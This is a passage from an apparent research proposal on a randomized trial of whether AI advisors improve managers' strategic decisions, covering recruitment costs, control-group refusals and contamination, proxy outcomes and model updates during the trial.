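If each of the 2,130 managers in the smallest version spent 20 hours on tests, at $50 an hour, their time alone would cost about $2.1 million, or about half of what the grocery chain would lose by getting its delivery decision wrong. Recruiting companies would be harder than paying for the managers' time. Rohrbeck and Kum got usable answers from 18% of the companies they invited to a survey. At that rate, the researchers would have to approach about 2,400 companies and ask them for much more than survey answers.

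Many firms may refuse to join the group without AI. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had this problem in its latest experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers' work. The results were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026). Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which makes AI look less useful than it is. *Cyborg evals* adds that 30% to 50% of the developers METR surveyed had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI.

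That essay proposes comparing people who use current models with people who use the next generation. That comparison would show whether a new advisor is better, but not what clients can do alone. A better solution is to ask firms to give up AI for only a few kinds of strategic decision, and promise them the advisor a year later. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested phased introductions like this.

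Some managers in that group would still consult a chatbot on their phones. If 30% of the group did, and it affected them as much as the official advisor affects its users, a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations would show up as 0.14. The trial would then need about twice as many firms to detect it, so it would be worth paying to find out which managers had used which tools.

### Slow results and fast-changing models

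A year is too short to learn whether a firm's strategy worked, so the trial would have to rely on tests that give results sooner. This assumes that managers who forecast and frame problems well also make better strategic decisions. The assumption is plausible, and Rohrbeck and Kum's study of foresight and profits offers some support, but it is unproven. Researchers could check it cheaply by following the firms' sales and survival in public records for another five years. However, profits vary so much for other reasons that even 426 firms might be too few to test it.

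AI models, by contrast, change too quickly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to use the same model version throughout a study, since an update halfway through would make the results hard to interpret. But a model chosen before a one-year trial would be well out of date by the time anyone published the results, and managers assigned to it might switch to a better one.

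For this question, it may be better to let the model improve during the trial. The trial compares two ways of advising, which depend on instructions that researchers can keep the same while the model changes. If both groups with advisors got each new model on the same day, the comparison would remain fair. The researchers could also test some firms after six months and others after a year, to see whether the difference between the two kinds of advice shrinks or grows as the models improve.
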